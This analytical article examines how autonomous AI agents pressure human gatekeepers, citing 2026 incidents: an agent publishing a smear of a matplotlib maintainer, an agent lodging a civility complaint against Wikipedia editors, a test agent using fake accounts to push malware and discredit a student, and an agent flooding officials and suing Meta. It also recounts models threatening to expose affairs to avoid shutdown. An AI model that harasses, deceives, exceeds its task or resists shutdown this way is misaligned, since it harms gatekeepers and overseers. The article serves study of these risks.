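# Reputational coercion of human gatekeepers by autonomous AI agents

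## What it means for an agent to coerce a gatekeeper

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. He recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). Reputational coercion means harming a person's reputation, or threatening to, in order to change that person's decision or their next one. People have long done this through smears, blackmail, mass complaints and lawsuits. An AI agent can now do much of the work, including finding the person who stands in its way, researching them and publishing an attack.

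A gatekeeper is a person who decides whether something goes ahead, such as a content moderator, a peer reviewer or an election official. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the gatekeeper is the maintainer. Outsiders propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which the maintainer accepts or closes. Shambaugh describes his own position with a phrase from security jargon, "supply chain gatekeeper", because much other software depends on what he lets through. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists "supply-chain gatekeepers" among the parties allegedly harmed in his case.

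An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a code repository. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Some operators write a persona file, a plain-text file that describes the character the agent should adopt and the principles it should follow.

Several other terms come from the study of human behaviour. A harassment campaign is a series of hostile acts against one person. Some of the forum members interviewed for *The View from the Other Side* (2017) emphasised persistence, such as opening new accounts after the target blocks the old ones. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) describes brigading as a simultaneous attack on a single target by a loosely coordinated crowd. A sock puppet is a false identity that makes one actor look like several independent people, so an agent with enough accounts could stage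 a brigade alone. A SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a weak legal claim that someone brings to burden or silence a critic or decision-maker, usually without expecting to win. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid a lawful and proper act because they fear the consequences for themselves.

### Coercion and its neighbours

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives a simplified version of his conditions, which also apply to gatekeepers. Suppose an agent wants to keep a maintainer from refusing its code. It tells the maintainer that refusing will have a consequence bad enough to make refusal worse for the maintainer than acceptance. If the maintainer believes this and accepts the code partly to avoid the consequence, the agent has coerced the maintainer under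 Nozick's conditions.

He would not say so if the maintainer held firm. On his account, a threat must succeed to be coercion, so one that fails is at most attempted coercion. The encyclopedia reports that most later writers seem to agree. The minority view, that a failed threat can still be coercion, suits gatekeepers better, because an institution that wants to protect its reviewers has to care about attempts. Whether someone gives in may depend on their mood that day, as the encyclopedia points out, but the conduct of whoever is pressuring them is the same either way.

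Another objection is that an agent with a blog has no power to enforce anything. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) calls Nozick's line the "pressure" approach and contrasts it with a view centred on what the coercer can enforce. The enforcement view is closer to the older tradition of Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant, who had the force of states in mind. By that standard the agent looks weak, since it cannot physically stop anyone from closing a pull request. John Stuart Mill took a wider view. He wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought stigma could work as well as law on people who depend on others' good will to earn a living. Reputational coercion fits Mill's view because the agent relies on an audience to supply the force it lacks.

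The encyclopedia does not count mere disapproval, emotional manipulation or wheedling as coercion. Persuasion is not coercion either, because an agent that answers a refusal with a better benchmark gives the maintainer a reason that concerns the code. Honest criticism can hurt much more and still be legitimate. A maintainer who rejects sound work for no reason may deserve public criticism, whether a person or an agent writes it.

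Philosophers distinguish offers, such as bribes, from threats by comparing each with a baseline. A maintainer who refuses a bribe to merge a change is no worse off than before, but one who defies a threat is. The choice of baseline matters when the harm has already begun. Suppose an agent has published a smear and proposes to delete it once the maintainer merges the code. The maintainer expects the post to stay up, so the proposal looks like a generous offer by comparison. Nozick gives an example with the same structure, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating in return for a service. Nozick uses the baseline that the victim would prefer, while Alan Wertheimer, in his influential 1987 book *Coercion*, uses how well off the person ought to be. The proposal to delete the smear is a threat under either baseline.

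Deception changes what the gatekeeper believes about the thing under review or about who is asking. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way. Sock puppets blur the distinction between threats and warnings. An agent that invents a bystander to tell a maintainer that "the community" is losing patience is issuing a false warning, but that warning is a disguised threat if the agent also controls the accounts that will complain.

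Volume alone can change what gatekeepers do without threatening anyone's reputation. In May 2026, according to a report relayed in Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI agents sent hundreds of junk packages to RubyGems, the package manager for Ruby, and the maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) compares the attack on Shambaugh with a December 2025 incident in which agents from a project called AI Village spammed prominent open-source developers with time-wasting "acts of kindness". He thought the attack on Shambaugh was significantly worse because it used Shambaugh's reputation to force an approval. Volume does become personal in what forum users call dogpiling, when hundreds of people message one individual, who feels threatened even though each message may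 be mild and the senders may not know about one another.

### A test

Four questions sort most cases:

1. Is there a demand, stated or plainly implied?
2. Does the harm fall on the person instead of the decision?
3. Are the claims false, or true but irrelevant to the decision?
4. Would the pressure stop if the person gave way?

The third question includes irrelevance because fact-checking alone would miss much of the problem. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of harassed researchers, found that the claims that set off ideological harassment were generally true but framed to defame. One example is a white supremacist group that attacks a Black researcher for being Black. This is vicious harassment, but it doesn't coerce a decision. It fails the first and last questions because the researcher could do nothing to satisfy the group.

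The fourth question cannot stand alone either, because an honest critic also stops once the gatekeeper corrects a mistake. The answer also depends on something that did not happen, so outsiders have to infer it from the wording of the attack or from what followed a concession. Motives are little help. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that researchers typically do not know the intent behind coordinated campaigns, and that the people running them often hide it.

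The questions identify a kind of conduct but not its severity. Wertheimer adds that a threat coerces only if the target has no reasonable choice but to succumb. A nasty post that forty people read would not meet that standard for most maintainers, but a credible accusation sent to an employer might.

Tests at the AI developer Anthropic in 2025, which Shambaugh recalls on The Shamblog, provide a clear case. Models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose extramarital affairs. The gatekeeper is whoever can order or cancel the shutdown. The demand is explicit, and the harm would be to that person's marriage and reputation. Even if the affair is real, it has no bearing on whether the company should shut the model down. The threat also gives the person a reason to comply only if the model would then stay silent. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, so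 they are more useful for illustrating the concept than for estimating how often agents do this.

The borderline case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The agent clearly demanded approval, and the pressure would presumably have ended once the maintainer gave it. Yet most of the effort went into deceiving the maintainer into mistaking malware for an ordinary contribution and one agent for several people. The only other pressure was the discomfort of being told by apparent peers that one is being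 unreasonable. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes one such message, "I don't think your warning is fair". This is a baseless complaint about the maintainer's behavior, but AISI describes no threat to the maintainer's reputation and no public attack on it. The incident was therefore deception with some personal pressure. It would have been reputational coercion if the false accounts had gone on to publicly accuse the maintainer of bad faith until the code was accepted.

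### Threats before a decision, retaliation after it

An agent makes a threat before the gatekeeper decides, for example by saying it will publish a damaging post if the gatekeeper refuses. The threat has to be credible, and if it works, the agent doesn't need to carry it out. Retaliation comes after the gatekeeper has refused, and on a strict reading of Nozick it is not coercion, because the agent made no proposal to the gatekeeper beforehand.

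Retaliation mainly affects the next decision. A maintainer who has been publicly attacked knows, when the next agent opens a pull request, that refusing it may lead to another attack. Other maintainers who read about the attack know this too. This chilling effect requires no further message from anyone. Retaliation also makes later threats easier to believe. Byman and Waxman's 2000 definition of coercion, quoted by EncycloReader, concerns force between adversaries and includes "the limited use of actual force to back up the threat". A published smear can back up a threat in the same way, whether the threat comes from the agent that published it or from a different agent that points to it.

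The distinction is less clear in software because a maintainer can reopen a closed pull request at any time. An agent that publishes a post after a refusal and still asks for the code to be merged is punishing the maintainer for one decision while pressing for another. Shambaugh read the post about him as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. An official who has certified an election has much less room to reverse the decision, so an agent would have to apply pressure before certification or aim it at the next count.

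### From refusal to resignation

The threat model has five steps: a gatekeeper refuses an agent's request, the agent researches the gatekeeper, the agent attacks or threatens them, an audience reacts, and the gatekeeper changes the decision or resigns.

The refusal often follows a written policy. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that 13.8 percent disallow autonomous agents. One project, Starship, specifically prohibits contributions through OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent in Shambaugh's case. Matplotlib required a human who could show that they understood the change. When a maintainer applies such a rule, speculation about their ego or insecurity is irrelevant to the decision, which quickly settles the third question of the test.

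By researching the gatekeeper, an agent turns a complaint about a project into material against an individual. It can also do this research before any refusal. In the AISI incident, the agent looked into the maintainers as part of its effort to win approval, and an agent that expects a refusal has good reason to prepare for one.

The effects of an attack depend on who sees it. *Hate Raids on Twitch* borrows a classification in which the audience for an attack can be the target, other people or both. In the study of harassed researchers, the trouble typically began when a well-connected member of an ideological community wrote about the researcher in the community's own forum. The hate mail and phone calls that followed were often invisible to everyone else. In blackmail, by contrast, the audience never sees the material, and the pressure comes from how the target imagines that audience would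 react. Shambaugh also worries that the audience could include machines, such as a chatbot that an employer asks to review a job application, though he does not say this has happened to him.

Coercion can fail at any step in the chain. In the AISI incident it failed at the last one, because the maintainer refused to approve the code. A count of changed decisions would miss resignations. When a gatekeeper resigns, the agent may get nothing it asked for, but a person willing to refuse is gone, and their replacement knows why.

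### Three sources of the conduct

An agent given a legitimate goal may choose to pursue it through an attack that nobody suggested. AISI reports that deception emerged in its test as a by-product of the agent pursuing its task, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

Careless configuration is another source. An operator may write a combative persona file or set a task that the agent cannot complete by permitted means. AISI accidentally did the second in a number of runs, when a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, so it did not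 do so in most runs under broadly similar conditions.

The remaining source is an operator's instruction that the agent carries out, which is hard for outsiders to rule out. Willison thought the attack on Shambaugh looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that an operator could easily prompt an agent to do it while staying in full control. In the fourth part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Even if the agent acted without direction, he could not tell how much of the persona file's combativeness came from the operator and how much from the agent's edits. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, and his estimates rest partly on the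 word of an anonymous operator.

The immediate harm to the target is the same whoever or whatever decided to write the post, because it is equally public. Shambaugh concludes that the exact scenario does not matter much, which seems right about the harm but less right about what giving in would achieve. If an operator ordered the attack, giving in teaches them that attacks work, and they may order more. If the agent chose the attack itself, there may be nobody to bargain with, and an appeal to the operator may reach someone who has not read the post. If the cause is a careless persona file, many agents can run on copies of it, so the next maintainer may meet the same behaviour from an agent with a different name. The target usually cannot tell which case applies while the decision is still open. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) expects both unintentional and directed harassment by agents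 to become more common, and in November 2026 he was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples.

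## Cases from 2026 in which agents fought a refusal

Four incidents in 2026 left enough of a record to reconstruct what a person or company refused, what the agent did next, who was directing it and whether the refusal held. Private individuals ran the first two agents on OpenClaw. The third was being tested at a government institute, and the fourth did much of the marketing for a small business owner.

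### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib, February

Shambaugh closed pull request 31132, which came from an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's open-source code. The request responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue" that described a minor speed improvement (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib's maintainers leave such issues undone on purpose, so that new programmers have something easy to learn on. Shambaugh had found this improvement himself, and he explains on The Shamblog that writing it up and benchmarking it took him longer than changing the code would have. He saw no point in spending that effort on an agent, and the project required a human contributor anyway.

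The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. In *WTF*, the German technology site heise quotes the core of the accusation, in which the agent compared its own claimed 36 percent speed gain with a 25 percent gain of Shambaugh's and concluded, "Judge the code, not the programmer." According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched the internet for personal information about him, used what it found to argue that he was "better than this", and presented hallucinated details as fact. In another post, "Two Hours of War", the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

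A day after the attack, the agent published "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", in which it wrote that it had "crossed a line" and would apologise in the pull request. The attack stayed online. The newsletter post *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* dates the attack to within four days of the agent's deployment, based on the agent's own website.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, they describe a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. They had told it to blog often so they could read about its work instead of getting messages. Their own messages were five or ten words long. When the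 agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts this, but the denials around it suggest that the operator left out a "not". The operator says that when the agent reported the criticism it was getting, they told it only to "act more professional". In a later comment quoted on The Shamblog, the agent wrote that guidance to stop arguing with maintainers had come after the incident, but this is weak evidence because the agent also appeared to name itself as the one who had deployed it and given the guidance.

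The best independent evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, which Shambaugh compiled using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period, which also includes the pull request and the apology.

Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75 percent, partly because of the activity record. He also notes that the agent researched him and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each faster than a person could have. The posts have the usual marks of AI prose, while the operator's statement is rambling and misspelled and uses a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll.

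Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 percent because outsiders can check so little. Nobody can verify the operator's anonymous statement, and the operator has released no logs of their messages to the agent. They could have sent it instructions at any point in the 59 hours. They also let it run for six days after the attack without explaining why. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story went viral. Profiting from it would be a motive, but Shambaugh suspects it was the work of opportunists with no connection to the operator.

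The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that a human was posing as an AI. Nothing like this had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. Shambaugh notes that the figure may include people who only prompted their agents.

The activity record is strong evidence against a human impostor, but much weaker evidence against an operator having ordered the attack. A private one-line instruction to the agent would leave no trace on GitHub, and prose that shows an AI wrote the post doesn't show who asked for it. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says the attack took up one or two of the 59 hours and acknowledges that someone could have been steering the agent for part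 of that period, though not all of it. The case against a direct order therefore rests mostly on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive.

The maintainers upheld the refusal. After further discussion, they decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. The agent's post won more support from the public. Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. The agent kept submitting code to other projects until Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, after which its GitHub account was no longer active.

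### TomWikiAssist and Wikipedia's editors, March

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of the next case. In the first week of March, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude and running on OpenClaw. One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop responding. The agent stopped replying, and another editor blocked the account.

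Several days later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length. It named its alleged operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent responded with a new section whose heading included "Conduct concerns".

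The complaint read like one from an experienced editor. The agent objected under the civility rule that the editor had called it a "clanker", a derogatory word for robots. It described the string as harassment, saying it interfered with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion. It also argued that asking who ran it was a personal attack on a private individual. The block kept it off the noticeboard where editors report misconduct, so it asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing the complaint for it. The agent then lost the right to edit even its own talk page.

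In a blog post called "The Interrogation", the agent accepted the block as fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and left out its own complaint against one of them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's objection that editors had interrogated it about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. On Moltbook, it warned other agents about the string. The blog is unreliable even on simple points. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), the agent wrote on 12 March that it had been editing for weeks before anyone objected, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been active for six days at most.

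Accounts differ on how much of this was the agent's doing. The agent wrote that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it picked the articles and made the changes without anyone's approval. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology firm Covexent, gave 404 Media a similar account of how it began, saying that Wikipedia was missing important material and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded from this that the agent was performing at its owner's direction.

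That goes further than the remark, which covers only the blog posts, and only as something that might have happened. It leaves open whether Jacobs had any part in the conduct complaint, which the agent posted on Wikipedia in direct response to an editor's action. The strongest sign of human involvement is in the agent's code. An editor found evidence in its GitHub change history that the operator had altered the code between the two uses of the string, which would explain why only the first one worked. If so, a person helped a blocked agent keep talking. But the agent had accused this editor, and The Wikipedian got no reply from the person it believed to be the operator.

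The block stayed in place. The complaint is a weak example of coercion because the agent never offered to drop it in exchange for being unblocked. The agent sought action against an editor for the editor's behavior, and the civility rule exists to address complaints about name-calling, although nobody wrote it with software in mind. The closest thing to coercion was the possible effect on other editors, who could now expect that questioning an agent might lead to a formal complaint and an unflattering blog post.

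On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors discussed a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings. The account simply shut down, and the editors blocked it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests, July

The agents in AISI's tests were supposed to break into a simulated computer network. AISI ran seven models, for a total of 122 runs, to compare an older practice network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block misuse of a model for hacking and that ordinary users cannot switch off. Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone or not to deceive anyone, and there was no live monitoring of the runs.

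Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 runs, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 35 runs, took the other two in a single run. AISI cautions that most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), that effort began when the agent mistakenly connected a real software developer to the exercise because the domain of his email address appeared in the test network's records. The agent tried to get malicious code into one of his projects, a network scanner called myNetwork, by submitting a pull request from an account named miraholt31. It presented the change as a fix for a crash.

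Before the maintainer had decided, Sinan Can Demir noticed the hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 firms had turned him down for internships. Reuters later identified him and checked his account against archived messages and emails, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

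The agent denied everything and, according to SC Media, kept insisting that the maintainer merge the change, at one point explaining the suspicious code as a leftover from private testing. A second account then joined in under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

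Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it. Claude, which came from the same company as the agent, helped to confirm that he was right. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir said he had assumed that he was arguing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and he learned that it was software only when AISI contacted him.

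Demir's part in the case is closer to reputational coercion than the maintainer's. The agent deceived the maintainer, but it attacked the credibility of Demir, who had no say over the merge. An agent can get past a gatekeeper by discrediting whoever warns them. If Demir had withdrawn his warning out of embarrassment, the maintainer would have seen two apparent users vouching for the code and nobody objecting.

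AISI's staff set the task but had not planned or approved any of this. Whether the agent was acting as though the people were real remains in dispute. SC Media reports that in its written reasoning the agent sometimes treated its surroundings as the real world and sometimes as part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tried to find out by experiment. They took the summary of earlier work from which the agent would have continued just before it submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated websites in place of real ones, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

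With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it keep working, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For instance, it argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers keep such files. A lack of information about the maintainer therefore does not explain the attack, although the experiments cannot show what the model "knew" in July.

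Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models, including three newer Anthropic models, did so in 1 percent or less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it believed they were real. The newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, which could account for their restraint. All the scenarios were hacking exercises, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work would invent a colleague to win an argument.

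AISI stopped the tests within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, and GitHub suspended the false accounts. AISI has found no resulting harm and no clear evidence of similar activity outside testing. It notes that it tested the models in configurations that are not commercially available. But it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

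In a smaller episode from the same tests, GitHub justifiably suspended an agent's account over malicious code, and the agent appealed through the proper channel.

### "Baby Mia" and Meta, November

In the last case, Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, used Meta's Muse agent, which he named Baby Mia, to handle his email and to make and post AI-generated videos on his company's Facebook pages. In early November, after he gave the agent access to the pages, Meta's moderation system flagged it as a suspected hacker and disabled his accounts. Thomas does all his marketing through Facebook ads, and he says that new enquiries stopped.

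Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, lists what the agent did next. It contacted:

- the office of Senator Tim Scott, with which it set up a call, and Thomas's representative in Congress
- the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, with a formal complaint to each
- the California attorney general, the FBI and, by fax, the White House
- the Better Business Bureau, several times
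- various lawyers and journalists, including four emails to Koebler, three of which went to spam
- Meta itself, with threatening legal letters

It also sued Meta in Oconee County on 16 November, valuing the lost work at $25,000 or more and asking for $75,000. Koebler obtained a copy of the lawsuit from the court.

Thomas told Koebler that the agent "filed the whole lawsuit herself" and that he had done nothing in the case, but nobody has published a log that would confirm this. The question of control is simpler here than in the other cases in one respect. Thomas knew what the agent was doing, approved of it and stood to gain from it, so the campaign was his whether he or the agent thought of the fax to the White House. He authorised the senator's office to use his information, and the office's form names "Baby Mia — AI assistant to Joe Thomas" as a contact to keep informed.

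After Scott's office became involved, a person from Meta contacted Thomas, and he had his accounts back soon afterwards. He is still suing. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the senator's office made the difference, since none of the agent's other messages is known to have produced a human reply from Meta. The lock-out lasted about a week, and Meta might have reversed it anyway once somebody looked at it.

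This case is borderline. There was an explicit demand, but the grievance may be sound. An automated filter shut down a man's main source of customers over an agent that Meta itself had supplied, and he had trouble reaching anyone who could fix it. It is normal for a constituent to ask a senator's office for help, and regulators take complaints from anyone. The target was also a company rather than an individual. Koebler names no Meta employee whom the agent criticised or threatened, and a filter has no reputation to lose. The central complaint was about the decision itself.

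The case still belongs here because the agent sent many complaints in parallel, some to bodies with no obvious power over a locked Facebook page, and added legal threats. If it had sent the same letters to a named moderator's employer and accused the moderator of misconduct, they would have put real pressure on a person, whether or not the accusations were true. Trying this would have taken Thomas just as little effort.

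### How the outcomes compare

The refusal stood in the matplotlib, Wikipedia and myNetwork cases, and Meta reversed its decision. Pressure alone may not explain the different outcomes, because some refusals were better justified than others. The matplotlib maintainers judged that the change was not worth making on technical grounds, TomWikiAssist itself called its block fair, and the myNetwork pull request contained malware. All three gatekeepers therefore had a good reason to refuse that they could cite publicly. Only Meta's decision was doubtful. None of the four cases shows what happens when an agent with a mediocre but defensible contribution puts pressure on a maintainer who is unsure.

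All four agents looked for third parties to take their side. MJ Rathbun appealed to internet readers, some of whom agreed with it but had no authority over matplotlib. TomWikiAssist asked other editors to file a complaint that it could not file itself. Mythos 5 invented a supporter. Baby Mia got help from a senator's office, whose inquiries a large company has reason to answer. That help depended on human staff judging the request worth taking up, and they might not have done the same for an agent that wanted its code merged.

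A refusal can also stand but still burden the person who made it. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply so that people would see his account before they came to believe the agent's. He calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had already recognised the author as an AI, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him, and he had earlier had his personal information removed from data brokers' sites. Demir was less prepared and came closer to backing down.

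In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of 18 agent incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) argue against judging such conduct by its outcome at all. They point out that in the myNetwork case the agent's means were bad and the result was harmless only because a human refused to merge the code. Their approach is sensible for deciding which behaviour to prevent, but the narrower question of whether agents can change gatekeepers' decisions has to be answered from outcomes, and there are very few to examine.

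### Cases that nobody counts

No census of such cases exists. The closest is the AI Incident Database, which collects harms of every kind. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 new incident IDs from May through July 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their own record contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it cannot show how often agents behave this way.

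Selection bias is probably severe for reputational coercion, judging by how the four cases came to light. Shambaugh refused and then wrote about it. Wikipedia's editors argue on public pages. AISI was monitoring its own network and chose to publish. Koebler heard about Baby Mia because the agent kept emailing him. If a maintainer merges a harmless but unwanted change to avoid a nasty blog post, it looks like any other merge from outside, and the maintainer has good reason not to disclose that the pressure worked. The maintainer may not even know that the pressure came from an agent, as Demir did not.

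Agents that accept a refusal also go uncounted. Maintainers routinely close pull requests from agents, and there is little to report when an agent simply moves on to another project. HermeneuticMind is on record only because Wikipedia's editors were already on alert. Without some idea of how many refusals agents meet and how many gatekeepers quietly concede, four well-documented fights are too little evidence to tell how common fighting back is or how often it works.

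A possible further case from November shows how little usually reaches the public. An anonymous forum moderator wrote to an advice blog, whose reply appears in computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026). The moderator had removed a new member's post that seemed AI-written and politely explained that the forum preferred human authors. The member protested, and soon a group of new accounts appeared in support. The moderator took the accounts for bots, but they could equally have been false identities run by hand, or the member's friends, and the blog's author had only the moderator's letter as evidence.

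## When pressure changes a gatekeeper's decision

A simple model can show when pressure on a gatekeeper would be expected to work, though four cases cannot show how often it does. The model assumes that both sides weigh costs against benefits, which people and agents do only roughly. It measures everything in dollars, so the harm from a smear is the amount the target would pay to avoid it.

A gatekeeper who would otherwise refuse gives way if:

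chance of attack × personal harm × (1 − share the institution absorbs) > value of deciding rightly + penalty for giving way

An institution can absorb part of the harm, for example by paying for a lawyer or answering the complaints itself. The value of deciding rightly includes a clear conscience and professional pride. The penalty for giving way is what the gatekeeper would suffer if others found out, from embarrassment to dismissal.

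An attacker acts if:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

Suppose a maintainer sees a 50 percent chance that refusing a change will bring a smear, and the smear would do $4,000 of harm. The project would absorb a quarter of that, leaving the maintainer with an expected harm of 0.5 × $4,000 × 0.75 = $1,500. The maintainer values keeping the change out at $1,000 and expects a $200 penalty for letting it in, so accepting it would mean a total loss of $1,200. This is less than $1,500, so the maintainer gives way. If the project absorbed half the harm, the expected harm from refusing would fall to $1,000 and the maintainer would refuse.

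Now suppose that researching and smearing someone takes $2,000 worth of a person's time, and that an agent does it for $20. Cutting every cost a hundredfold is a simplification, since real costs would not all fall at the same rate. The gains and chances of success below are also invented.

| Gatekeeper | Gain if the decision changes | Chance of success | Expected gain | Worth attacking at $2,000? | Worth attacking at $20? |
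|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum moderator who removed a post | $50 | 10% | $5 | No | No |
| Maintainer who rejected a minor change | $500 | 10% | $50 | No | Yes |
| Wikipedia editor who deleted a firm's article | $5,000 | 5% | $250 | No | Yes |
| Platform moderator who suspended a shop | $10,000 | 10% | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| Maintainer who could let malware into a widely used package | $1,000,000 | 1% | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |

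The maintainer of the widely used package was already worth attacking. The newly exposed people are those in the middle of the table. Many are volunteers who have never needed protection because nobody would have spent $2,000 to attack them.

Cheap attacks also suit an attacker who does not care which gatekeeper gives in. The $2,000 that used to pay for one attack now pays for a hundred. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99 percent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because maintainers talk to one another and would recognise the pattern over time.

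The gatekeeper's decision also depends on the attacker's costs. When a smear cost $2,000, the maintainer in the example might have estimated a 10 percent chance of being smeared. The expected harm would then have been $300, and refusing would have been easy.

### Why honesty is not enough

Economists have mostly modelled improper influence as bribery, which an honest official can turn down. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models honest politicians facing groups that can only threaten them. Without these groups, the wish for re-election is enough to make the politicians choose good policies in all circumstances. When the groups are present, even honest and able leaders may, in some circumstances, adopt bad policies or put off reforms. Honesty doesn't prevent this because the politicians are trying to avoid a loss, like the maintainer in the example, rather than selling anything.

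Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should therefore want to make harassment more expensive and holding office more rewarding. They add that a rational public may choose to ignore negative reports about a politician's personal life. Smears would then lose much of their power, but voters would also ignore some true reports that they ought to care about.

Di Tella told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that he had known several people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. He had also seen parties leave reformers to face later attacks alone, which in the model corresponds to a party absorbing none of the harm.

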